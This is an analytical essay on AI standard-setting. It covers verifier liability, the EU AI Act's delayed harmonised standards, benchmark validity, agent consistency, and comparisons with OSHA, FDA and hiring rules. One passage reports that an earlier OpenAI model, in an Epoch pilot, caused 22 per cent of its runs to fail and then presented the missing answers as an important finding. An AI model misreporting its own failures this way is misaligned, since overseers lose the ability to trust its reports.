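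Another remedy is to make verifiers pay damages for careless work. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable to women with the implants, until a Paris appeal court ruled against it in 2021. A verifier that expects such a judgment has a reason to make surprise visits even if the law doesn't require them.

But liability can also drive checkers away. The Dodd-Frank Act removed an exemption that had protected rating agencies from some lawsuits over ratings in bond prospectuses. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, which the rules required for asset-backed bonds. Sales of those bonds stalled, and within days the SEC waived the requirement.

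The FRONTIER Act goes to the other extreme. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proved, by "clear and convincing evidence", that wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, since no small testing firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But a fine of several years' fees for a negligent report would be more proportionate, because it would punish careless verifiers without exposing all of them to ruin. The bill instead relies on the threat of revoking a verifier's licence, which will be hard to carry out if only two or three firms can do the work.

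## Who knows enough to write the requirement

Governments can license verifiers and judges can appoint experts, but neither step helps unless somebody knows how to test an AI system and what result would be good enough. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026), the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that two groups each hold part of this knowledge, but they rarely understand each other and few people know both fields well. AI safety engineers think about how systems fail and how to measure the risk before release, while lawyers and regulators think about who is responsible for harm and what rights people have to challenge a decision.

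Cofone identifies a gap in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, and Article 15 requires the system to be accurate. The Act does not say what a company should do if nobody can effectively oversee its most accurate system. It leaves such questions to harmonised standards, and the bodies writing those standards missed their August 2025 deadline.

A company that has to document its compliance before a standard exists decides what "accurate" requires. Cofone argues that the company's paperwork then becomes the working meaning of the law, because courts and regulators have nothing else to compare the system with. In the welfare example, the vendor might write that one wrongful flag per 100 honest claims is acceptable, and a judge might later find no other figure on file. Cofone would therefore judge any rule by whether a regulator can use it to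 hold a company to requirements the company didn't choose. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 fails that test on error rates because it lets the company set the limits.

A judge does not have to accept the vendor's figure. Learned Hand refused to treat the tug owners' usual practice as the legal standard, and Cofone gives no example of a court adopting a company's documentation in this way. But claimants who offer no standard of their own tend to do badly. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he could not show what a careful developer would have done.

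### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Cofone's main example is a real case that closely resembles the invented welfare agency. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration used a risk-scoring algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. It wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and parents with immigrant backgrounds were far more likely than others to be among them. Cofone argues that a published limit on errors, or a published standard for human review, would have forced a correction before the harm accumulated.

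That is probably right about the software, but much of the harm came from what officials did after it flagged a family. They often treated small paperwork mistakes as fraud and demanded that families repay years of benefits. Until 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted an interpretation of the law that required parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not account for a small part of their childcare costs. A test of the software that treated the officials' decisions as correct would have counted many of these families as rightly flagged.

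Some people in the tax administration understood the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer there, advised managers that the agency had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but they did not follow her advice. So a lack of expertise was only part of the agency's trouble. A limit on wrongful flags would have helped if somebody outside the agency had decided which flags were wrongful.

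### A threshold from 1978

Cofone's other example is a rule that did combine law and measurement. American law has banned discriminatory hiring since 1964, including the use of tests that exclude one group more than another without good reason. The statute did not specify how large a difference counts. In 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines that did, and the four-fifths rule comes from them.

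The employer divides each group's pass rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a test, the ratio is 35/50 = 0.7, and the employer has to justify the test. If 40 women pass, the ratio is 0.8, which meets the threshold.

The rule is easy to apply, but it behaves oddly at the extremes.

| Case | Higher pass rate | Lower pass rate | Ratio | Under the rule |
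|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass a test | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | Suspect |
| 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women pass | 50% | 42% | 0.84 | Acceptable |
| Software clears all honest claimants except 9.5 per cent of seasonal workers | 100% | 90.5% | 0.905 | Acceptable |

In the first case, one more successful woman would bring the ratio to 0.8, so the result could easily be due to luck. In the second, luck could hardly explain a gap of 800 people. The drafters foresaw both problems, so they let agencies act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant, and discount larger ones that are based on very few people.

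The third case applies the rule to something its drafters did not have in mind. Everyone the software wrongly flags is a seasonal worker, yet it passes comfortably, because the rule compares how often people in each group succeed, and nearly everyone does. A regulator who compared the shares wrongly flagged would find 9.5 per cent among seasonal workers and none among the rest. The rule suits a hiring test that turns away half the applicants, but it would miss serious discrimination in any system that rarely makes mistakes.

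The guidelines also set out how an employer could defend a test that failed the rule. One way was to show that people who scored well on the test later did the job well, and that the relationship was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The agencies could draw on professional standards for judging tests, which psychologists had published since the 1950s, and they intended the guidelines to be consistent with those standards.

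Cofone notes that neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the hiring law, has written an equivalent for machine-learning tools. He recommends that lawyers and engineers draft rules together from the start, instead of one group reviewing the other's text. He also wants research funders to fund the development of terms that both groups can use. Both ideas are sensible, but joint drafting worked in 1978 partly because technical experts already agreed on a method. Engineers still disagree about whether their tests of AI systems measure what they are meant to.

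### What AI tests measure

Psychologists say a test has predictive validity if its scores predict the later performance people care about. AI developers mostly report benchmark scores, the results of standard sets of questions or tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares them to school exams and says a score supports a claim about new cases only if certain conditions hold. The most familiar condition, which the rule of three also depends on, is that the test items resemble a random sample of those cases.

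Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested predictive validity directly. They gave 23 openly available models four well-known tests of common sense, then eight other tasks that ought to need it, such as identifying someone's false belief or judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible. They controlled for each model's size and general ability, since a strong model tends to do well at everything. Across model families, the common-sense scores consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks. Revised versions of the four tests, two with problematic questions removed and two with reworded questions, did not predict substantially better than the originals.

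These were fairly small models from older families, and the eight tasks were themselves tests, one with only 31 items. Still, the result warns standards committees that cleaning up a benchmark can make it a better-built exam without making it a better guide to performance.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps instead of answering one question, have further problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found badly designed tasks in 7 of 10 popular agent benchmarks. On one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks, so a regulator who set the pass mark at 35 per cent would have approved it. Other benchmarks use a second AI model to play the customer. In one experiment, swapping that model changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. A standard that named the benchmark but not the simulated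 customer would let a company pick the easiest simulated customer.

Grading is another source of error. Suppose two graders each approve 90 per cent of answers at random, without reading them. They will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. Two real graders with the same approval rates who agree on 85 per cent of answers have therefore barely beaten chance. The usual correction divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives

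(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17,

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. He proposes a minimum of 0.80 for any grading that decides whether a company may release a system or has complied with a law.

Caban chose the 55 papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share may be lower in the field as a whole. Some benchmarks also need no second grader, because a fixed rule checks whether, for example, the right booking is in the database. His idea that errors in tasks, simulated users and grading multiply is more speculative. He calls it a heuristic, and nobody has yet measured the grading part for any of the benchmarks he examined.

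### The same task, five times

Software that gives different answers to the same question causes a separate difficulty. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service. They gave each model every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, they score the model's consistency on that task as

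(2*p* − 1)²

and average the scores over all tasks. The score is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

Two agents can both be right 80 per cent of the time and still get different scores. The first completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time and fails the other 20, so it scores 1. The second completes each task on four attempts out of five, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An office could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but it would have to check everything the second one did. A rule that required 80 per cent accuracy would treat the two agents the same.

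Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the study's overall measure, which combines consistency, how well a model handles changed conditions, and how accurately it estimates its own chances of success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models did worse when only the wording of the request changed. But newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules.

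The experiment used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. It included just 26 of the customer service benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Companies have also released newer models since the tests. But even software with better average scores can create a legal problem if its results are inconsistent. If an investigator reruns a disputed claim and the software now clears it, the claimant cannot easily prove the earlier mistake unless the agency kept a record.

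Bisconti and Galisai suggest how a standard could allow for answers that vary. A laboratory would measure the system once with the sources of randomness fixed, repeat the test under changes that resemble real use, and report how much the results varied. The standard would then need a limit on that variation, which somebody would have to choose.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were about level at the top. Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts, and grades the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on this work and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the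 six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The percentages are shares of a checklist that Epoch would apply to a human colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round, says that a score of 65 per cent still means a failed task, because a manager would send back any work with that score. In one pilot experiment, an earlier OpenAI model set a limit on text length so low that 22 per cent of its runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

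The tasks come from a single organisation whose own staff did the grading, so another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite one. That uncertainty makes it harder to set a threshold. Suppose a ministry wants AI that would satisfy at least 75 per cent of Epoch's checklist. Fable 5.2 would qualify and GPT-6.2 Astra would not, but any minimum score on the index would admit both or exclude both. The ministry could raise the minimum to be safe, but it would then reject some good systems. Or it could test the systems on its own work, which costs more and requires staff who can grade the results.

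The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, similarly concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) adds that an average can hide failures that affect minorities or novice users, as it would for the seasonal workers.

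Public benchmarks also omit some of the dangers that frontier laws address. Caban cites an analysis that compared about 195,000 benchmark questions with the EU's list of model capabilities. The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Companies and government institutes run private tests on some of these subjects, but a committee cannot cite tests it has not seen.

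### Where the experts are

Cofone expects companies to fill the gaps in the law because they are closest to their systems. Interviews suggest that many companies do not know how to fill them either. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI for *European AI Standards*. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 employees and included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They complained that the AI Act's requirements came without clear procedures for verifying compliance, and they were unsure what evidence would be enough, particularly on bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had built its system but did not know which methods of validating its performance an assessor would accept.

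Several companies expected compliance to be expensive even though the result was uncertain. Some providers estimated about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time. Legal technology companies reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Companies have reason to emphasise such costs, and Kilian runs an AI testing business that might gain from stricter requirements. The interviews also predate EN 18286, but its draft would probably not have answered the manufacturer's question.

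Only a small fraction of the 23 actively helped write the standards, although more than 300 experts sat on the European committee. Kilian and colleagues would like more standards that set a performance level and let each company choose how to reach it. They acknowledge that this requires deep technical expertise on the committees and say more technical experts must join the drafting.

| Group | People | What they can examine | What they usually lack |
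|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The engineers who built the system | The model, its training data and often records of its use | A reason to publish bad results, and certainty about what regulators will accept |
| Government institutes | More than 100 technical staff in Britain, far fewer in the United States | Unreleased models, when companies agree | Records of what went wrong for customers |
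| Standards committees | More than 300 experts in Europe's AI committee, and over 1,000 in the national committees behind it | Whatever members choose to share | Access to the models themselves |
| Courts' experts | A few specialists, whom each side normally hires | Internal documents and the disputed system, once a lawsuit begins | Other systems to compare it with |

The table leaves out the organisations that use AI. A welfare agency knows which flagged cases investigators later cleared, and a hospital knows which patients turned out to be ill, but they might not know how the vendor tested the software. To find out whether a test predicts real outcomes, somebody has to compare its results with these later records. A company can do this privately for its own product, but only a body that can demand both sets of records, such as a regulator with statutory powers, can do it for a whole market.

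### Checking a test against real use

The dispute over who knows enough to write the requirement would end, at least for one kind of system, if somebody produced a test that predicted failures in use. A simple experiment could check such a test. Before release, a laboratory tests several products that it did not use to design the test, and publishes a predicted error rate for each. After a year of use, independent reviewers count the actual errors. The test is good if the predicted rates are close to the actual ones and rank the products in roughly the same order.

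Counting wrongful fraud flags takes little extra work, because investigators already examine the flagged claims. At one wrongful flag per 1,000 honest claims, the agency would find about 980 in a year. Random variation in a count of that size is about 6 per cent either way, so the agency would learn the true rate quite precisely. If the laboratory had predicted 300, its test was wrong by a factor of about three. Missed fraud takes more work to count, because reviewers must check a random sample of the claims that the software passed.

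As the Dutch case shows, if investigators treat honest mistakes as fraud, the record will confirm the software's flags even when they are wrong. Someone outside the agency would have to recheck a sample of the flags that investigators upheld.

General-purpose models are harder to study in this way because there are few leading ones, and with few products even a useless test may rank them correctly by luck. The rank correlation between two rankings is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. To make luck an unlikely explanation at the 5 per cent level, it must reach about 0.42 with 23 models and about 0.89 with six, the number that Epoch graded. Even 23 models provide less evidence than the count suggests, since models from one family resemble each other, which is why Gevers and Daelemans also checked their predictions on families that they had left out.

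A model with thousands of uses has an error rate for each, and a test that predicts mistakes in contract summaries may be a poor guide to mistakes in medical advice. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment for each important use. Testers can check predictions about catastrophes only against lesser events, such as successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

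## Who keeps up when the technology changes

A vendor may replace its software before a test can be checked against a year of real use. This is one form of the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, he argued, some new products would fall under obsolete rules and others under none.

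To keep up, an institution has to write the first requirement, revise it when the systems or the evidence change, and withdraw it if it proves wrong. It can do one of these quickly and another very slowly. American workplace regulators issued about 425 limits on chemicals in 1971, within weeks of opening, and most have not changed since.

### Forty-one months to a first standard

The European Commission ordered standards for high-risk AI systems 14 months before the AI Act became law, when GPT-4 was two months old. Most of the dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

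| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for the standards, due in April 2025 | 0 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act | 14 |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes | 23 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline | 25 |
| October 2025 | The two bodies adopt a fast-track procedure | 29 |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt an amendment postponing the high-risk duties | 36 |
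| July 2026 | The two bodies adopt EN 18286, on quality management | 38 |
| October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 | 41 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | 55 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 63 |

Sources give different dates for the extended deadline. European Parliament Research gives August 2025, while *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the committee's own presentation to national governments, gives August 2026. No standard met the earlier date, and only EN 18286 met the later one.

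The presentation gives three reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, the many interests involved took time to agree, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the two bodies had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards in areas that had no established methods.

He also points out that European standards are often late. The revision of one cement standard has taken more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. The timing of standards under the newer Cyber Resilience Act suggests that AI may not be a special case. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first such standard to 18 November 2026,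 23 months after the act took effect. EN 18286 appeared about 24 months after the AI Act, although the Commission had requested it much earlier relative to its law than it did the Cyber Resilience Act standard.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided on the fast track when they met on 14–16 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see for information and final comments. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the two bodies would publish it without the usual formal vote. They would save any comments from the consultation for the next edition, so a valid objection would not change the version that companies first had to follow. They aimed to have the standards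 ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Some committee members protested. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith sees a conflict between meeting the Act's deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. CEN-CENELEC called the procedure exceptional and temporary, and said anyone could still comment in the consultation. But experts who had spent two years negotiating a draft would get a brief chance to comment on a text that a few colleagues had finished.

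The Commission had also departed from normal practice. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, found that its officials took an active part in the working groups' discussions, especially on fundamental rights, and that the EU acknowledged this was exceptional.

The legislators eventually postponed the deadline through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which cites the missing standards as one reason. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and public benefits by 16 months, from August 2026, and the duties for regulated products by 12 months. At 980 wrongful flags a year, the welfare agency would wrongly flag about 1,300 people in 16 months. Without the delay, the Act might still not have protected them, because EN 18286 lets a company choose its own limit, but the vendor would at least have had to test and document its system.

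Companies had a good argument for the postponement, since proving compliance without a standard is expensive and the result is uncertain. But by tying the duties to the standards, the EU let the slowest draft standards delay the statute. The EU had an alternative, because the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. According to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, a spokesman said in April 2025 that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives.

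EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act in late October 2026. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment, and datasets and bias were outstanding, as was the trustworthiness framework, which covers accuracy. The welfare agency's vendor can therefore look up how to organise its quality system, but the European document on testing accuracy is still a draft.

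### A code in nine months

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It relies on a Code of Practice that its AI Office commissioned from 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the first meeting on 30 September 2024. That was ten weeks after the Act's target but three weeks before the duties on these models began.

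The experts were quick partly because they did not need anyone's vote. They read the comments and decided what to change, whereas a standards committee has to settle sustained objections. They were also writing for a small number of companies, most of which already had safety policies.

Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter also set their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, and must justify them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

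Some of the work that the experts skipped had to be done later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which appeared 15 months after the Code, examines a single commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk. The Code requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report says this requirement needs more clarification than the other two in the commitment. It interprets the requirement based on its wording, its purpose and the surrounding law, then adds practices from other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist. So the experts had a usable text in nine months, but companies needed more time to learn what parts of it meant.

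### The limits of 1971

The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started faster than any other regulator in this comparison. The 1970 act that created it required it to adopt existing federal and consensus standards in its first two years, without hearings or public comment. Its limits on chemicals in workplace air took effect on 29 May 1971. According to OSHA, most of them originally came from a 1968 list by a private scientific association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists.

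To change a limit, OSHA had to do much more. It needed a proposal, public comments, a hearing if anyone asked for one, and substantial evidence for its conclusions. From 1980 the Supreme Court also required it to find that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing limit. The 1971 limits had needed no such finding, so a bad limit was easier to keep than to replace. By 1988 OSHA had issued 24 standards for specific substances. At that rate, reviewing the original limits would have taken about 300 years.

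OSHA tried to update its exposure limits for air contaminants in a single rule. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) records that the rule, published in January 1989, lowered 212 limits and created 164 for substances that had none. The public had 47 days to comment before a 13-day hearing. Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was too thin, and trade unions because they thought the limits were too weak.

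In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), a federal appeals court accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances in one rule. But it held that each limit needed its own evidence and explanation, and it struck down all of them. On 23 March 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits, while stating that many were out of date and did not protect workers enough. The 164 substances that the rule had covered for the first time lost their federal limits, though some states kept the stricter rules.

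The court removed a rule that it thought OSHA had not justified, but it did not find that the new limits were worse than the old ones. A judge who strikes down an AI standard could bring back an older and weaker one, or leave nothing in its place. The EU's procedure is more flexible. After a formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament, the Commission can withdraw a harmonised standard's citation, or keep it with restrictions. If a standard relied on the airline benchmark that an idle agent could pass, the Commission might restrict only that part and leave the rest in legal effect.

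GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months from first public notice to final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The fastest was the mass update that the court threw out. Officials and experts blamed extra procedures, changing political priorities and strict review by judges for the delays. OSHA has to show that a standard is feasible in every industry it affects, and it mostly needs employers' permission to visit the workplaces where it collects the evidence.

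Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. The nine standards with a timetable set by Congress or a court took an average of 55 months, compared with about 100 for the rest. Some of that difference probably has other causes, since Congress sets deadlines on subjects it cares about, and it exempted at least three of these standards from some of the usual procedures. Congress also requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years, a duty that OSHA does not have.

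OSHA's emergency powers have been of little use. The agency issued nine temporary emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. In 1983 it estimated that six months under a stricter asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the projection too uncertain. A regulator that tried to stop a new AI model based on a forecast might face the same objection and have much less data than the asbestos researchers had.

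ISHN's *OSHA* (2015) reports that 95 per cent of OSHA's exposure limits had not changed since 1971, and quotes the agency's head calling them "dangerously out of date". OSHA now publishes newer limits from California, a federal research institute and the hygienists' association beside its own, and warns that a workplace can meet the legal limit and still be hazardous.

### Approving next year's version today

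The FDA can now let manufacturers revise AI medical devices without reviewing each revision. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer must apply again to make a significant change. That process suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every month. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the "predetermined change control plan", which Congress authorised in late 2022. The agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

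Skin-lesion software is one of the FDA's examples, according to the consultancy Exponent (2025). With invented details, a plan for such a product would work like this:

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make. It might retrain the software every three months on photographs from new types of camera.
2. It describes its method, including where the new photographs will come from, how it will keep test photographs out of the training data, and what result a new version must achieve. It might promise to release no version that misses more than 5 per cent of melanomas.
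3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the method controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. If the FDA authorises both, the company can release each version that passes, without another application. A change outside the plan, such as a new disease to diagnose, may still need one.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the August guidance, stress that the company must make the changes exactly as the plan specifies. The agency fixes the permitted kinds of change and the pass mark, and the company can keep improving the software within those limits. The welfare agency could do the same by requiring every new version of its fraud detector to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest claims.

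Repeated tests give bad software repeated chances, however. With 3,000 error-free cases as the pass mark, a version exactly at the limit passes 5 per cent of the time. If the vendor submits such a version every month, the chance that at least one passes during the year is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 per cent.

To bring the risk for the whole year back to 5 per cent, the agency could allow each monthly test a twelfth of it, about 0.4 per cent. Each test would then need about 5,500 error-free cases instead of 3,000. The vendor should also never see the same test claims twice, because it could tune its software to them. If each claim took an hour to check, monthly updates would keep about 37 investigators busy all year, and quarterly updates about ten. Frequent updates therefore create much more work for whoever has to check them than for the vendor.

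Few companies use the procedure so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Many of those devices may predate the final guidance.

Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model. A manufacturer can say in advance that it will add photographs from new cameras, but an AI developer often does not know what its next model will be able to do until after training. A plan could still cover narrower changes, such as new safeguards or small rounds of further training.

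### Comparing the times

The table compares these cases with the pace of AI development. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between, which is a new leading model about every six months.

| Instrument | Period measured | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | EU AI Act, from proposal to publication | 39 | European Parliament Research |
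| Judgment, small claim | *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from the chatbot's advice to the ruling | 15 | The tribunal's decision |
| Judgment, federal appeal | The ruling on workplace limits, from the rule's publication | 42 | OSHA |
| Agency rule | Average of 58 OSHA standards | 93 | GAO |
| Agency rule with a set timetable | Average of nine of those standards | 55 | GAO |
| Consensus standard | ISO's usual range | 18–36 | Interviews with people who write or use standards |
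| Consensus standard supporting a law | EN 18286, from request to citation | 41 | European Parliament Research |
| Code by appointed experts | EU Code of Practice, from first meeting to final text | 9 | The Commission's announcements |
| Professional guidance | The American Bar Association's opinion, from ChatGPT's release | 20 | The association's opinion |
| Leading AI model | Average gap between OpenAI's releases, 2023–2025 | 6 | OpenAI's announcements |

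These periods start at different points, so small differences between them mean little. Only the Code comes close to keeping pace with new models. EN 18286 took as long as about seven model releases, and an average OSHA standard took as long as 15.

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards bodies are quicker than regulators because regulators must go through compulsory steps, such as impact analyses and public comment, and learn about new technology late, since they are not in the laboratories where companies develop it. The evidence that private bodies write first standards faster is mixed. ISO's range of development times is much shorter than OSHA's average, but OSHA is slow even for an agency. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency, which implies an EPA average of about five years. OSHA also has to set binding limits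 and show that every affected industry can meet them, while EN 18286 leaves the limits to each company. European standards writers spent slightly longer on a quality system standard than the EU's legislators spent on the whole AI Act.

Companies' engineers sat on the European committee, so late information did not cause its delay either. The committee's secretariat blamed the complexity of the work, the search for consensus and the experts' inexperience. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards bodies often recreate the delays of government to make their decisions legitimate, and that beyond some size extra members add gridlock without adding legitimacy. They also warn that shortcuts can leave minorities feeling shut out, as happened with the European fast track. They could fairly reply that a committee working to a government's legal specification is a poor example of private governance, and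 that industry consortia move faster. Nobody has collected comparable figures for consortia, so their greater speed remains a prediction.

Their claim holds up better for revising standards. The hygienists' association has kept updating its list since the 1968 edition, while OSHA has hardly changed the table it took from that edition in 1971, and many large companies have adopted stricter internal limits. But the association has an easier job because it considers only health. It says that nobody should turn its values into legal standards without also weighing costs and feasibility, which is what takes OSHA so long.

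Legislators can change a statute quickly too, if enough of them agree. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted it about six months later. It mostly postponed or simplified duties, which is easier to agree on than a new limit.

### What goes out of date

The argument for limiting formal standards bodies to process rules depends on those rules lasting longer than numerical requirements. The earlier cases only partly support this, because some numerical requirements became outdated much faster than others.

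The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations looked doubtful within months because it was only a proxy for a model's abilities. A test can also stop being useful when its questions leak into training data or every product passes. By contrast, the boiler code's safety factor stayed at 5 for more than 30 years. The chemical limits of 1971 became outdated, but mainly because toxicologists learned more about low doses.

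Rules about evidence have lasted best. The FDA's 1970 definition of an adequate and well-controlled study is still in force in much the same form, though drug companies have since moved from simple chemicals to gene therapies. It has lasted because it describes how to make a fair comparison and does not depend on how a drug works.

Process rules can be equally durable, but this is because they don't specify how well a system must perform. A requirement to put someone in charge of risk will make as much sense in 2040 as it does now, but a company could meet it while wrongly flagging one honest claimant in 50. The Code of Practice needed no revision on this point for newer models, but it did need a separate report to explain who should be in charge of what.

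*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues against settling these questions too early, because some uncertainty about what a law requires lets developers, auditors and regulators learn by negotiating its meaning in practice. It points to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. The EU expects every member state to have at least one running by August 2027. In a sandbox, the welfare agency could learn that seasonal workers need their own test, before anyone writes a standard that leaves them out.

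A sandbox works if the supervisor records the errors and passes on what it learns. Without one, the vendor and the agency would face the same uncertainty and learn from it in ordinary use, while claimants went without their payments and nobody had to publish how many people were affected.

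## Who influences the standard and who answers for it

CEN and CENELEC saved time by letting a few experts finish the delayed AI drafts, but this gave those experts more influence over the text. Who employs them and who can overrule them therefore matters more. The usual worry is capture by the regulated industry.

An industry can capture a rule-maker, usually without bribery, by supplying most of the information it uses, paying for most of the people at its meetings, or offering its officials better jobs. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" it covers. He tested the idea on a technical standard, the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, officially to protect their roads. Stigler found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, but so did states where farmers owned many trucks and states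 where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Capture is hard to prove because a rule that companies like may also be a good rule. Farm states, for example, may simply have needed heavier trucks. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on the subject, say that proving capture requires evidence that an industry meant to push a rule away from the public interest and succeeded.

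Companies can influence even the standards that courts set. The law professor Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a company facing many lawsuits can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the others, so its strongest cases produce most of the precedents. The problem is cruder in professions, where members may regulate their own competitors. In the 2000s North Carolina's dental board, on which practising dentists held most of the seats, sent at least 47 letters telling people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the dentists who had complained to the board were worried about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in 2015 that antitrust law applied to the board because the state did not actively supervise it. A licensing board run by AI auditors might react in the same way to cheaper rivals.

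| Institution | How firms or members gain influence | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Lobbying, donations, ready-made drafts | Voters, and courts on constitutional grounds |
| Court | Choosing which cases to settle | Higher courts and the legislature |
| Regulatory agency | Supplying information and staff, offering jobs | Courts and the legislature |
| Standards body | Sending employees to draft and vote | Antitrust courts, and any government that gives the standard legal force |
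| Professional association | Judging their own trade | Antitrust courts, state boards and the legislature |

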